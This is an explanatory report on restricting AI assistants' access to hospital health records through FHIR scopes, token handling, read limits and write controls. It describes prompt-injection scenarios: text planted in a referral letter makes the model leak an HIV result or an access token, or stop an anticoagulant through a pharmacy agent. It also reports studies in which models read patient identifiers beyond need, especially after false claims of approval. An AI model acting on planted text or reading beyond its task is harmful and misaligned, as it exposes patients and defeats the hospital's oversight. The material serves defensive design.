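The assistant would ask for `launch`, to learn which chart is open, and `openid fhirUser`, to learn who the doctor is. For the record itself, it could request these:

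| Scope | What the assistant can do | What the scope refuses | What it allows beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `patient/Patient.r` | Read the patient's name and date of birth | Changing the address, or searching for patients | Reading contact details |
| `patient/Encounter.rs` | Read the dates of the admission | Closing the admission | Reading about visits years ago |
| `patient/Condition.rs` | Read diagnoses | Adding a diagnosis | Reading diagnoses unrelated to this admission |
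| `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` | Read allergies | Deleting an allergy | Very little |
| `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | Read prescriptions | Prescribing, changing or stopping a drug | Reading old prescriptions |
| `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | Read kidney function and potassium | Adding a result, or reading social history | Reading every laboratory result, including an HIV test |
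| `patient/DocumentReference.rs?category=clinical-note` | Read earlier notes | Changing a note | Reading sensitive notes from any department |
| `patient/DocumentReference.c` | Save the draft summary | Changing or deleting any document | Saving other kinds of document, or a final version |
| `patient/ServiceRequest.crs` | Look up existing orders and create the potassium test | Changing or cancelling an order | Ordering an MRI scan, or 34 blood tests |

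The assistant has separate permission to read orders because permission to create them doesn't include reading them. Without it, the assistant could propose a test that someone had already ordered. The assistant has no permission to update documents because that permission would also cover documents written by other people. This means it can't revise a summary after saving it, but the doctor can edit the draft in the EHR.

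The table doesn't include signing because none of the five letters stands for it. In FHIR, a field in each order marks it as a draft or active, and plain permission to create orders covers both. So the EHR has to use its own rules to block active orders from the assistant.

The connector should also check which scopes it has been granted. According to HL7, a server may grant access to all of a patient's data when the application asked only about allergies. A few lines of code can compare the granted scopes with the list the hospital approved and stop the launch if the token is too broad. Relying on users to limit access works badly. US Core requires servers to let users approve only some of the requested scopes, but HL7 observes that people who see a "select all" option often use it.

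### Do search limits apply to writing?

A scope that lets the assistant create potassium tests and nothing else would be useful, but it is uncertain whether a server would enforce it. When Mandel and Feltner (2020) discussed the draft syntax in *September 2020 Connectathon*, Feltner asked whether limits such as "laboratory" applied only to searches, since search is the only operation that uses query parameters.

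Version 2.2.0 of SMART does not explain how a search limit would apply to something that does not exist yet. Its syntax allows a limit after any of the five letters, but HL7's laboratory example covers only reading and searching. SMART itself does not make any particular search limit mandatory. US Core requires some for Condition and Observation, but only for reading and searching (`.rs`). A server can therefore meet all these requirements and still be unable to restrict which orders an application creates.

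Some servers go further. Health Samurai's *SMART* documentation, for the company's Aidbox FHIR server, gives clear rules. When an application creates a resource, the resource has to match the limit. When it updates one, both the old version and the new version have to match, so that the application can neither take over a resource outside its scope nor move one out of it. With such a server, the hospital could replace the last scope in the table with two:

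`patient/ServiceRequest.rs`

`patient/ServiceRequest.c?status=draft&code=2823-3`

The number is the code for potassium in LOINC, a standard list of laboratory tests. The assistant could still look up any order, but it could create only draft orders for potassium tests. The server would reject the MRI order but would still accept 34 draft orders for potassium tests.

Support for search limits on write scopes is very recent. Aidbox accepts them only from version 2608, and earlier versions reject such scopes. Aidbox also rejects any search limit on a `system/` scope, although hospitals would most want one for service accounts. Until more servers support these limits, hospitals will usually have to keep the list of permitted tests in the connector or the EHR's own ordering rules. Before relying on a scope, a hospital should try to create something the scope ought to forbid.

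### What scopes leave out

The user's own permissions, which SMART leaves to the EHR, limit what an application can do within its scopes. Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes* gives the example of a user who may not view clinical information. If an application run by that user tries to read patient data, the server refuses the calls, even if the scope seems to permit them.

A server can also apply rules that scopes can't express. Knaap and Mandel (2021) mention hiding the records of VIPs and refusing changes to an observation once its status is final. So a hospital has to know the doctor's role and the server's other rules, as well as the tool's scopes, to find out what the tool can do. A stricter server rule may still limit a tool whose scopes are too broad.

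An application given the scope `patient/Observation.c` to record blood pressures can create other observations too, so it could enter a potassium result that no laboratory measured. If the nurse using the application is allowed to enter all kinds of observations, the nurse's permissions won't prevent this either, and the content of each write has to be checked.

A token can contain scopes that have no effect. Aidbox enforces scopes only if the token also contains a field called `atv` with the value 2. Aidbox adds this field to tokens that it issues for SMART applications, but a hospital that uses a separate identity provider has to configure the field there. If the field is missing, Aidbox accepts the token and ignores the scopes, according to Health Samurai. The server's access policies still apply and deny requests by default, but if a hospital had written broad policies and relied on scopes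 to narrow them, the tool would have all the access those policies allow. Everything would appear to work, because the tool's legitimate requests would still succeed.

### Why the connector should hold the token

A SMART access token is a bearer token, so the FHIR server accepts it from whoever presents it. If the token is in the text the model reads, the model can repeat it in a summary or send it to an outside website, and an attacker can plant a sentence in a referral letter to make the model do this. The token may also end up in conversation logs or with the company that runs the model. An agent that can run its own code could use the token to bypass the connector.

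The connector can attach the access token after the model outputs its request, so the model never needs to see the token.

The connector should also attach the token only to requests for the hospital's own FHIR address. A FHIR resource can contain a link to another server, and HL7 tells applications not to follow such links blindly with the token attached, because that server could steal it. The risk is greater when a model chooses what to fetch next, since an attacker may have planted the link.

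HL7 points out that a breach of a server holding many users' tokens can affect all of them, while a theft from one device is more likely to affect one user. The connector can reduce this risk by keeping each token only for the length of a session. It must also keep sessions separate, or one doctor's request may go out with another doctor's permissions. A hospital should know who runs this software and who is responsible for it. Epic's terms for outside developers make the developer solely responsible for privacy breaches, security flaws and data saved incorrectly to patients' records.

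### The confused deputy

Suppose a hospital gives all its staff a chat assistant that answers questions about patients, and connects it to the EHR through a service account that can read every chart. A receptionist, who can't open laboratory results in the EHR, asks the assistant for a neighbour's HIV result. When the assistant requests the result, the EHR checks only the service account's permissions, not the receptionist's, and returns it.

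Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that carries out a request from someone with low ones. The problem is much older than language models. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that has no permission to see the phone's location but gets it through the settings app, which does have permission. The problem can occur without prompt injection, and a better model would not prevent it unless someone had given it the rules on what receptionists may see.

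Delegated access solves the receptionist's case, because the EHR checks the receptionist's own permissions. Let *S* be what the token's scopes permit, *U* what the signed-in person may do, and *P* what the hospital has configured for a service account. The tool can then do only what lies in both sets:

delegated access = *S* ∩ *U*

service account = *S* ∩ *P*

The second line doesn't include the person asking. A hospital could program the connector to check each user's role before using the service account, but the hospital would then have to maintain a second copy of the EHR's permission rules, and the two copies would gradually stop matching.

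The problem grows when agents call each other. For example, the discharge assistant might be able to ask a pharmacy agent to check for drug interactions. The pharmacy agent's service account can change prescriptions because the agent also handles substitutions when a drug is out of stock. Suppose a sentence in an old letter causes the discharge assistant's model to try to stop the patient's anticoagulant. The assistant's own token doesn't allow this, but the assistant can ask the pharmacy agent, whose credential does. The patient then loses a drug that prevents strokes, even though neither agent has exceeded its own permissions.

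Each agent added to a chain of agents brings its own permissions. If any agent can message any other, text that reaches the least privileged one may be able to trigger actions that use all of their permissions. A hospital that reviews its agents one at a time would miss this, because each would look reasonable by itself.

Ji and colleagues built SEAGENT, a defence that treats messages between agents as actions to control. An administrator labels each agent, function and database with security attributes. Software outside the models tracks how information moves between these components and follows written rules to allow a step, block it or ask the user. In their tests, no attack succeeded, including confused-deputy attacks, and the agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones. An earlier design that isolates each function behind its own model reduced task success by up to 34%.

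The result is encouraging for controls outside the model, but it depends on someone writing good rules. Ji and colleagues define a violation as any action beyond the minimum the user's request requires, and acknowledge that no one usually knows this minimum in advance. They also assume that an agent oversteps only when an attacker prompts it to, but no attacker prompted OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal.

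### Passing on authority, and the standards for it

A more direct remedy is to have the second agent act with the first user's authority. The pharmacy agent would receive a token derived from the doctor's, and could do only what the doctor, the discharge assistant and the pharmacy agent were all allowed to do. Because the assistant cannot stop a drug, the pharmacy agent could not stop one on its behalf.

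A 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), RFC 8693, provides part of what is needed by defining how to exchange one token for another. The new token can name both the person and the software acting for that person, and it can list earlier software in the chain. However, a server that receives the token must base its access decision only on the person and the current software, not the earlier software. Listing the earlier software doesn't narrow the permissions, so the authorization server has to do that at each exchange.

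Work specific to AI agents is at an earlier stage. Engineers have submitted drafts to the IETF that would add an agent's identity to the OAuth approval step, but anyone can submit a draft, and drafts are not binding. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software agents and asked for comments. It proposes a project and sets no requirements for hospitals or vendors.

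*SMART Permission Tickets*, a work-in-progress HL7 draft, describes a ticket that carries a list of SMART scopes. The EHR grants only the scopes that appear in both the ticket and the application's request, then narrows them further by local policy. This would suit an agent that receives a task from another organisation's system. The draft does not yet cover special FHIR operations such as `$everything`, which returns a patient's whole record at once, so a server would need a separate rule for those.

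HL7 has also been developing a Permission resource, which first appeared as a draft in FHIR release 5 and has been carried into work on release 6. It would give hospitals a common format for recording who may do what with which data, and could describe some of the rules that SMART leaves to each EHR. The EHR would still need software that reads those rules and refuses requests that break them.

SMART currently has no prefix or label for an agent, so an authorization server treats the discharge assistant like any other application. A hospital can still register each agent separately, with its own scopes and key. If the pharmacy agent misbehaves, staff can then revoke its access without also stopping the discharge assistant.

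## Reading: limiting which records and which parts a tool can see

The discharge assistant's token limits it to one patient's record, but that record may go back thirty years and include a psychiatric admission and an HIV test. The assistant needs only a small part of the record to write a discharge summary. A hospital can restrict access further, down to single fields, though any limit may also hide information that belongs in the summary.

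### From the patient down to the field

| Limit | Possible rule for the discharge assistant | What can enforce it | What the rule might hide by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Only the chart that was open at launch | The access token, and the connector's comparison of identifiers | A mother's infection that affects her newborn |
| Encounter | Notes from this admission only | The connector, which adds the encounter to each search | A drug reaction during an earlier stay |
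| Resource type | Allergies, diagnoses, prescriptions, results and notes, but no billing data | The token's scopes | Anything that staff filed under an unexpected type |
| Date range | Laboratory results from the past year | The connector, which adds the dates to each search | The patient's kidney function before the illness |
| Sensitivity label | No psychotherapy notes | The EHR or FHIR server, which reads the label | A psychiatric drug mentioned only in those notes |
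| Field | Name and date of birth, but no address | The connector, which removes the other fields | The address to which a letter should go |

SMART has no scope prefix for a single encounter (FHIR's word for a visit or a hospital stay), so the connector usually has to limit the tool to one encounter. The connector should also set the date range, because if the model chooses the dates, the range is only an instruction that the model may not follow.

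A sensitivity label marks a record that needs extra protection. Each FHIR resource has a place for such labels, but a person or program must apply them correctly, and the server must act on them. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) gives the example of a cardiologist's agent checking for drug interactions. The rules let it read allergies, prescriptions and cardiac diagnoses, but not billing data, psychotherapy notes or psychiatric diagnoses.

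This line is hard to draw in practice. Suppose the patient who is going home on a new diuretic also takes lithium for bipolar disorder. Some diuretics can raise lithium to toxic levels, so the assistant needs to read the lithium prescription, but anyone who reads it can guess the diagnosis that the rules hide. If the hospital hides the prescription too, the summary may leave out a dangerous interaction. Labels on whole documents don't solve this, since an unlabelled cardiology letter may mention both the lithium and the reason for it.

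### Searching by a hidden field

Removing a field from the results doesn't keep it secret if the tool can still search by it. Suppose that a connector deletes every date of birth before passing data to the model, but lets the model search for patients born before a given date. The model can ask whether a particular patient was born before 1960, then before 1940 or 1980, and so on, halving the range each time. A century contains about 36,525 days, and

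2¹⁵ = 32,768 < 36,525 < 65,536 = 2¹⁶,

so 16 searches are enough to find the exact date.

A single search can reveal a hidden diagnosis. FHIR's `_has` search parameter can find patients who have a condition with a certain code. The reply contains the patient's resource and no diagnosis, but a match confirms that the patient has the condition. Sorting by a hidden field or counting the matches can also reveal the diagnosis.

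The server or connector therefore has to refuse any search that uses a field the tool may not read, wherever in the search that field appears. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes a way to find those fields in database queries. Ordinary software parses each query and lists every table and column in it, including columns that only narrow the search, so the check does not rely on the model to report what it used. A test of nine exchanges between departments on a sample company database found no leaks. This shows that the method can work, but it is little evidence of how often it would fail in a hospital.

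### Filtering before the model reads

Many tools find relevant text by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. The search ranks documents by how well they match the question, so without a permission check it can return documents the user isn't allowed to see. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), searches without a permission check leaked other organisations' data in 98% to 100% of attempts.

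*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce access permissions. The hospital can store permissions with each passage and apply them during the search. This works well until a policy changes and somebody has to update every passage. It can keep the most sensitive documents in a separate store, which gives strong isolation but duplicates data. Or it can let the search return everything and then discard what the user may not see. This last option is the easiest to build, but the book rates it insufficient on its own because the forbidden text has already left the store and a single faulty filter would pass it to the model.

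Discarding documents after the search can also make answers worse. If the search returns the ten best matches and the filter removes eight of them, the model receives two documents, even if twenty permitted ones ranked just below. A search that applies the permissions first would have returned ten permitted documents.

A survey of 118 studies by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Protection Is Not One Event*, supports early filtering. In one of those studies, searching first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. Another study used row-level security, in which the database adds a permission condition to every query so that forbidden rows never leave it. This reduced leakage between organisations from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries.

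According to *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this built in but MySQL doesn't, so how well a hospital can confine an agent can depend on which database it bought years ago. The database also needs the identity of the user behind each request. If the EHR connects under its own account, as it commonly does, the software has to pass along the clinician's identity in a way that the model can't change.

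Some developers use a language model to decide whether a request fits the user's role. *ARBITER* (2025) tests such a filter. Liu and colleagues report that it was right for 85% of 389 queries, and that a simple fixed filter did slightly better on a combined measure of leaks and false alarms. But fixed rules depend on correct labels. One defence in the survey remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the document labels.

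### Reads that leave no trace in the answer

A hospital might instead check the finished answer and remove anything the user should not see. By then, the model has already processed the data, and the company that runs the model may have received it too. An answer can contain nothing inappropriate even though the tool read far more than it needed.

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often this happens. They planted traceable false identifiers in 100 synthetic patient records and ran 374,000 trials with five models. One function returned ten identifiers, including the patient's name, address and insurance number, while two others returned clinical data without them. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease, needed no identifiers.

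Even under the strictest instructions, three of the models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) read identifiers needlessly in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In roughly half to nine-tenths of those cases, depending on the model, no identifier appeared in the answer. When the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved all function calls, the three models read identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with about 1% or less for a plain request. These figures exclude trials whose instructions encouraged the model to gather everything.

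The other two models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 made no needless reads, and GPT-5.5 made none under the two stricter sets of instructions. But under the milder of those two sets, Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of required reads, such as looking up a telephone number to verify it.

Lee and colleagues also tested checks that run before a read. Acting as a checker, Opus 4.8 blocked all 1,356 needless reads that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed, and wrongly blocked 0.57% of 3,832 necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, as expected, because the researchers had used the same classification to decide which reads were needless. The result is still useful for a product with a known task. If a hospital knows that its discharge assistant never needs an insurance number, it can leave out the function that retrieves one, so no checker has to judge the request.

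### MedCP: three layers of read-only access

MedCP, a system at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lets researchers query hospital data in ordinary language. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a Model Context Protocol server that connects a language model to two databases. One holds the records of more than six million patients, and the other links diseases, genes and drugs. The model writes the queries and interprets the results, but MedCP runs the queries without giving the model the database credentials.

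Three layers keep MedCP's access read-only. First, the model has instructions to write only queries that read data. Second, the connector checks each query. A query for patient records must begin with `SELECT`, `WITH` or `DECLARE`, and the connector rejects it if it contains a command such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `DROP`, `ALTER` or `EXEC`. The connector checks queries to the other database against a similar list. Third, MedCP connects to both databases through read-only accounts.

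The connector's check is a technical control, but a list of forbidden words is a crude one. In SQL Server, which holds the patient records, this query creates a new table:

`SELECT * INTO new_table FROM person`

It begins with a permitted word and contains none of the six forbidden ones. The list can also block harmless queries. A researcher who searches for "foot drop", a weakness that makes it hard to lift the front of the foot, might have the query rejected because it contains `DROP`. If the software also looks for the letters inside longer words, a ban on `SET` (on the list for the other database) rules out "onset". A proper parser avoids many of these mistakes, but its developers still have to anticipate every command that can change data.

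The read-only role avoids this problem because the database checks every query against the account's permissions, whatever the prompt contained or the connector let through. The query above would fail because the account has no permission to create a table. This layer can still fail if an administrator gives the account additional permissions, so staff should test it by logging in with the account and attempting a harmless write.

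A read-only role can still be very broad. SQL Server's standard read-only role, which MedCP uses, lets an account read every table in the database. That is acceptable here because UCSF had removed patients' identifying details before researchers got access, and MedCP sends no free-text notes to outside services. MedCP works on this research copy and not on live charts, so it couldn't help a doctor with a patient they are seeing. If a hospital connected the same design to live charts, the tool would still be blocked from writing to them, but it could read every patient's identifiable record.

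Answers can still be wrong when access is safe. On 100 research questions, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.27 out of 2 with both databases. One answer about trends in potassium scored 0, partly because of a mistake with units.

### An assistant inside Epic in Brussels

By contrast, the assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, reads live, identifiable charts, but only one patient's at a time. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it during a one-month pilot. The hospital then offered it to all its physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months.

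The assistant starts from within Epic through a SMART launch. Epic issues a token that limits the data by the user's role, the selected patient and the permissions configured for the application, so the assistant can read only what its user could already open. Each conversation is limited to one patient.

Software outside the model also chooses which parts of the chart to include. It adds allergies, long-term conditions, medications and immunisations, then up to 20 signed documents totalling at most 50,000 characters. It takes only discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports from the regional network that links Brussels hospitals, and only the ten most recent. The developers set these limits to fit the model's input and avoid overloading the network, but the limits also reduce how much information the model receives.

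The hospital runs the model on its own server, and the core system needs no outgoing internet connection. The developers made a local copy of medical literature because a search sent to an outside website could leak patient data. The study measured whether clinicians used the assistant, so it is good evidence that such limits work on a busy ward, but it is not evidence that they would withstand an attack.

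### How a read-only tool can disclose records

A tool that can't change anything can still leak a record if it reads private data, reads text from outsiders and has some way to send information out. Suppose the discharge assistant can also look up drug advice on the web. A referral letter in the chart contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the patient's HIV result added to the end. The model requests the page, and the attacker's server records the address, including the result. The developer may have classed the web lookup as read-only, since it only fetches pages.

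A tool may leak patient data without having a web function. If the model puts an image link into its summary, the doctor's browser may load the image automatically and send whatever the link contains to an outside server. So the software that displays the summary should block outside images.

Blocking outgoing connections is the strongest remedy, because it matters much less what the model tries to send. The Brussels assistant can open only links on a hospital-approved list. If a tool has to search an outside source, the hospital should check the search terms as well as the results, since the model can put a patient's details into a query.

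Some tools have to send messages. If the discharge assistant sends the signed summary to the patient's general practitioner, the connector should take the address from the hospital's directory, never from the model's output. The harder case is a tool that may read confidential data and send messages to many people, where each permission is reasonable by itself. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes barring an agent from sending anything outside the organisation once it has read confidential content in the same session. An ordinary permission check can't enforce this because it evaluates each request separately, so the software has to track what the agent has already read.

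Limiting the rate of access reduces the scale of a leak. Suppose a service account can read 500,000 charts and an attacker who controls the tool can copy ten per second (these figures are invented). Copying everything would take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. With a limit of 100 patients an hour, it would take 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months, which gives staff a good chance of noticing. The limit should count patients rather than requests, because reading one chart properly can take dozens of requests. A rate limit would not protect a celebrity whose chart is the only one the attacker wants.

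Data can also leak through the assistant's memory. If the assistant still holds one patient's details when the doctor opens the next chart, it may put them in the wrong summary. Stored answers can also bypass permissions. A psychiatrist might ask for a summary that includes restricted notes, and a physiotherapist might later receive the stored copy without the EHR checking their permissions. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that can discard the data after each summary. If a hospital keeps answers, it should check the reader's permissions each time against everything the tool read to produce the answer.

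### Roles, attributes and consent

All these limits depend on somebody deciding who may read what. Role-based access sets permissions by job, so a ward doctor can open clinical notes and a receptionist can't. It is simple to manage, but a ward doctor's role may give access to thousands of patients' records.

Attribute-based access uses more facts, such as the department, the time, the purpose, or whether the patient is currently under this doctor's team. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) describes MediRAG, a system that works this way across several hospitals. It checks the user's organisation, role and department before searching a hospital's records, then checks each document, and refuses access unless a rule allows it. Such rules suit AI tools because a hospital can treat the tool itself as an attribute. For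 example, a doctor might be allowed to read psychotherapy notes in person but not through the discharge assistant. However, the rules depend on accurate facts, and a hospital that is slow to update its team lists will lock out a doctor who has just taken over a patient.

Consent-based access also takes the patient's wishes into account. A patient might allow one specialist to see an episode of care and refuse another. These choices can contradict one another, and many systems detect this only when someone requests the record. The software in Muslim and Grégoire's *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) checks each new choice before it takes effect, and rejects any that contradicts an existing choice or would lock clinicians out of records they wrote. But each choice in their model names a healthcare professional, so a patient would have no way to let a doctor read a note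 while keeping an AI tool from processing it.

Hospitals can combine the three approaches by requiring a request to pass all of them. The discharge assistant would then read a note only if the doctor's role permits it, the patient is on the doctor's ward and the patient has not objected.

### Break-the-glass access

Strict access rules can be dangerous in an emergency. If an unconscious patient arrives and the doctor on duty has no permission to open the chart, break-the-glass access lets the doctor open it anyway. The doctor states a reason, and someone reviews the access afterwards.

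An AI tool should not be able to use this by itself. The safeguard works because a clinician has to give a reason and may have to defend it later. A model can produce a plausible reason for any request, and nobody can discipline it if the reason is false. It may also accept a user's claims too readily, as the tests with false claims of approval showed. If the assistant meets a restricted record, the connector can report that access is restricted and leave the decision to the doctor. Even that message can reveal too much, for example when only one clinic's records are restricted, so the hospital may prefer to show it only in the EHR.

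It is less clear whether the tool should be able to read a restricted chart once the doctor has broken the glass. Emergency doctors have a strong case for allowing it, because refusing access would remove the tool's help when they have the least time. In Brussels, they were spending an average of 20 minutes per patient on the available information, and in the pilot they made particular use of the assistant's summaries.

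When emergency access widens a doctor's permissions, the tool shouldn't automatically receive the extra access. A tool with delegated access and broad scopes may gain the restricted records on its next request, even though no one decided that it should. A hospital can test this by using emergency access ("breaking the glass") on a test patient while the tool is running.

A better arrangement is to require a new launch, with a separate token that covers one patient and expires soon. Muslim and Grégoire propose something similar for clinicians. Their system uses readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen to infer the type of emergency, then looks up which parts of the record are relevant to it. A separate authority issues a token that names the clinician, the patient, those parts of the record and an expiry time. In simulations, this withheld most of the irrelevant data. However, the system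 relies on a table of what matters in each emergency, which may be wrong in unusual cases, so a doctor should be able to widen the access by giving another reason.

The tool's output also needs a limit. If the assistant reads a restricted psychiatric note during the emergency and includes it in the discharge summary a week later, after the emergency access has expired, everyone who receives the summary can read it, and the disclosure can't be undone. The connector should therefore keep anything the tool produces under emergency access separate from ordinary drafts and apply the same restrictions as those on the source records.

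### What narrow access costs

Any limit on what a tool can read can make its answers wrong. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 clinical questions about real patient data and found that difficulty retrieving the right FHIR resources critically affected the answers. The agents had this difficulty with data they were allowed to read, and access limits add to it.

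Physicians in the Brussels pilot chose reasons for 16 negative ratings, citing omissions in six, factual errors in two and an invented statement in one. One physician noticed that the assistant could read imaging reports but not pathology. Griot and colleagues traced an omission to pathology results that the hospital had not indexed correctly in FHIR. Another physician called the system "amazing" but complained that it couldn't see the patient's cancer history. Physicians rated only about 6% of the answers, and missing facts are harder to spot than false ones, so the number of unnoticed omissions is unknown.

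A missing allergy is the clearest danger. If the server doesn't offer allergy records or the request fails, the model may receive nothing and write that the patient has no known allergies. Kazemzadeh and colleagues propose labeling each part of the chart to show whether the software found data, searched and found none, couldn't get the data because the server doesn't offer them, hit an error, or never searched. The summary can then list allergy records as unavailable, which prompts the doctor to check. The design has no test results, but it takes little work to build, and a hospital could add another label for records that its access rules withheld.

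The limits can also vary by type of record. For the discharge assistant, a one-year limit may be fine for routine blood results, but it would be wrong for allergies, since a severe reaction to penicillin twenty years ago still matters. It is harder to set a limit for old notes, because most are irrelevant and a few are vital. The assistant could read recent notes by default and let the doctor add an older one with a click.

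Before a hospital settles on a rule, it can test how the limit affects the assistant's summaries. It can take a few hundred past discharges, run the assistant once with everything the doctor was allowed to see and once with the narrower view, and have clinicians compare the results. If the summaries from the narrower view miss an allergy or an interaction such as the one between lithium and the diuretic, the limit is too tight. If the summaries are equally good, the assistant did not need the additional data.

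## Writing notes and clinical facts: drafts, narrow operations and checks before saving

When the discharge assistant shows a wrong answer on the screen, only the doctor who reads it may see the mistake. If the assistant saves the mistake in the record, colleagues can come across it for years, and other software may act on it the same night. The possible harm depends on what the tool writes, so a hospital should decide on each kind of write separately.

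| Kind of write | Example | What can happen if it is wrong | Permission for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft outside the record | A summary in the assistant's own window or in an email | The doctor copies the mistake | Yes |
| Draft inside the record | An unsigned summary in the chart | Colleagues read it before the doctor has checked it | Yes, as a new document |
| Signed note | The final discharge summary | Other clinicians rely on it, and copies leave the hospital | No, the doctor signs |
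| Coded fact | An allergy, a diagnosis or a blood pressure | Software acts on it, often before anyone reads it | No, the doctor enters it |
| Update | Changing an allergy from severe to mild | It replaces something a clinician had checked | No |
| Deletion | Removing an allergy | The warning disappears, perhaps without a visible trace | No |

Updates and deletions come last in the order because they can destroy correct information, whereas a new entry leaves the old ones in place. The order is approximate, since deleting a duplicate draft does less harm than adding a false allergy.

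Other AI tools that search the chart may also treat an unsigned draft summary as evidence and repeat any mistakes in it. The assistant in Brussels avoids this with the hospital's own documents because its software selects only signed ones.

### Stanford's drafts by email

A summary tool can be useful without any write access. Stanford Health Care tested one, MedAgentBrief, for ten weeks with 11 physicians on an inpatient unit, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Every night the tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of patients' stays. It started from the admission history and the latest note, revised the draft against the other notes in date order, and added citations. It then sent the draft by secure email to the physician, who could use or ignore it.

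The tool produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used them in the final paperwork in 57% of cases. In safety feedback on 100 summaries, physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented statements in 2%. The omissions were typically plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis. Physicians rated about 88% of these summaries as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators concluded that it posed no risk.

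If those 100 summaries were typical, about 255 of the 1,274 contained an inaccuracy. A tool that saved every nightly draft to the chart would have made all of these visible to colleagues. Because the drafts were emailed instead, a bad one reached the record only if a physician copied it. But the emails create another copy of patient data outside the EHR's access rules, so the hospital has to protect and eventually delete them.

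Physicians saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant, although nearly a third of them estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes. Their average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, but individual scores rose for two of the ten who answered the survey.

Similar tools are already in routine use. Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS hospital trust in London, has used an AI tool for discharge letters since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence of its safety before then, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*.

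### Why coded facts matter most

A doctor can read in a note that a patient has type 2 diabetes, but much of the hospital's software can't use that sentence. If someone adds the diagnosis to the problem list, the EHR stores it as a code, such as 44054006 in SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms. Any program with access can then find every patient with that code and act on the diagnosis.

Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* describes the allergy list as a safety tool that supports decisions when clinicians order drugs and nutrition. If the list includes penicillin, the EHR can warn a doctor who orders amoxicillin. A false entry may lead doctors to choose a worse antibiotic, and a missing entry removes the warning. Vital signs are used to calculate scores that alert staff when a patient is deteriorating, so an invented oxygen level can cause a false alarm or hide an emergency.

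Codes also have effects outside the practice or hospital that enters them. In England, the diabetes codes in general practitioners' records determine whose details go into a monthly data extract for the eye screening service. The official guidance *Diabetic eye screening* (2023) describes a patient whose details never reached the service because the practice had used incorrect codes. Because an incorrect code can affect care elsewhere, the discharge assistant should mention a possible new allergy in its draft and leave the coded entry to the doctor.

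### What outside software can write

According to Epic's public list of interfaces, other companies' software can use FHIR to add clinical notes, allergies, problems, vital signs and flowsheet entries to a patient's record (flowsheets are the grids in which nurses chart repeated measurements). The list has no FHIR operation for updating or deleting a clinical note, allergy, problem or vital sign, or for adding a laboratory result.

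However, besides its FHIR interfaces, Epic lists a service that accepts messages in HL7 version 2, an older standard, and can pass them to another interface. A hospital should check that an AI tool's credentials don't also work for that service.

Epic's list names each operation but doesn't describe what happens afterwards. A new allergy might appear in the chart immediately or wait for a clinician to accept it, so the hospital has to check each operation's specification and then try the operation on a test patient. ModMed, which sells EHRs to specialist practices, requires the practice to reconcile any allergy that software adds or changes before it reaches the patient's chart.

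Some products do not accept draft notes. Oracle's *Create a document reference* accepts only final notes when an application acts for a clinician. In *DocumentReference Preliminary Status*, a question on Oracle's developer forum, Brown asks how to create preliminary documents for clinicians to sign, since the documentation offers no such option. Halaxy's *Create DocumentReference*, by contrast, lets the application mark a note as preliminary or final.

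HL7's *Writing Clinical Notes*, non-binding guidance for American systems, also does not cover drafts. It describes a direct write, in which a clinician clicks to save and the EHR files the note at once. Servers may hold notes for review, but the guidance describes this only for notes that patients submit.

In a hospital that uses Oracle's interface, the discharge assistant would therefore have to keep its draft in its own window and send it only after the doctor approves it. Sending it as final for the doctor to correct later would defeat the purpose of a draft. Where the interface accepts both preliminary and final notes, the connector should always set the status to preliminary. If the model chose the status, it could publish a note by outputting the wrong word.

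### A safe write, step by step

Suppose the hospital extends the assistant so that a nurse can dictate a patient's last blood pressure before discharge. A developer could give the model a general function that creates any FHIR resource, but the model would then choose the type, the code, the patient and the unit. A single-purpose function leaves much less to get wrong:

`record_blood_pressure(systolic, diastolic, time)`

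The connector fills in everything else. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires a vital sign to have a status, a category, a patient, a time and, if one exists, a LOINC code for what was measured. Numeric results use standard units. The connector takes the patient from the open chart and always uses the same category, code and unit (millimetres of mercury). The model therefore can't use it to record a potassium result, which a plain scope to create observations would allow. For apps that patients use, HL7 defines a scope limited to vital signs, but a server may support only the broader one.

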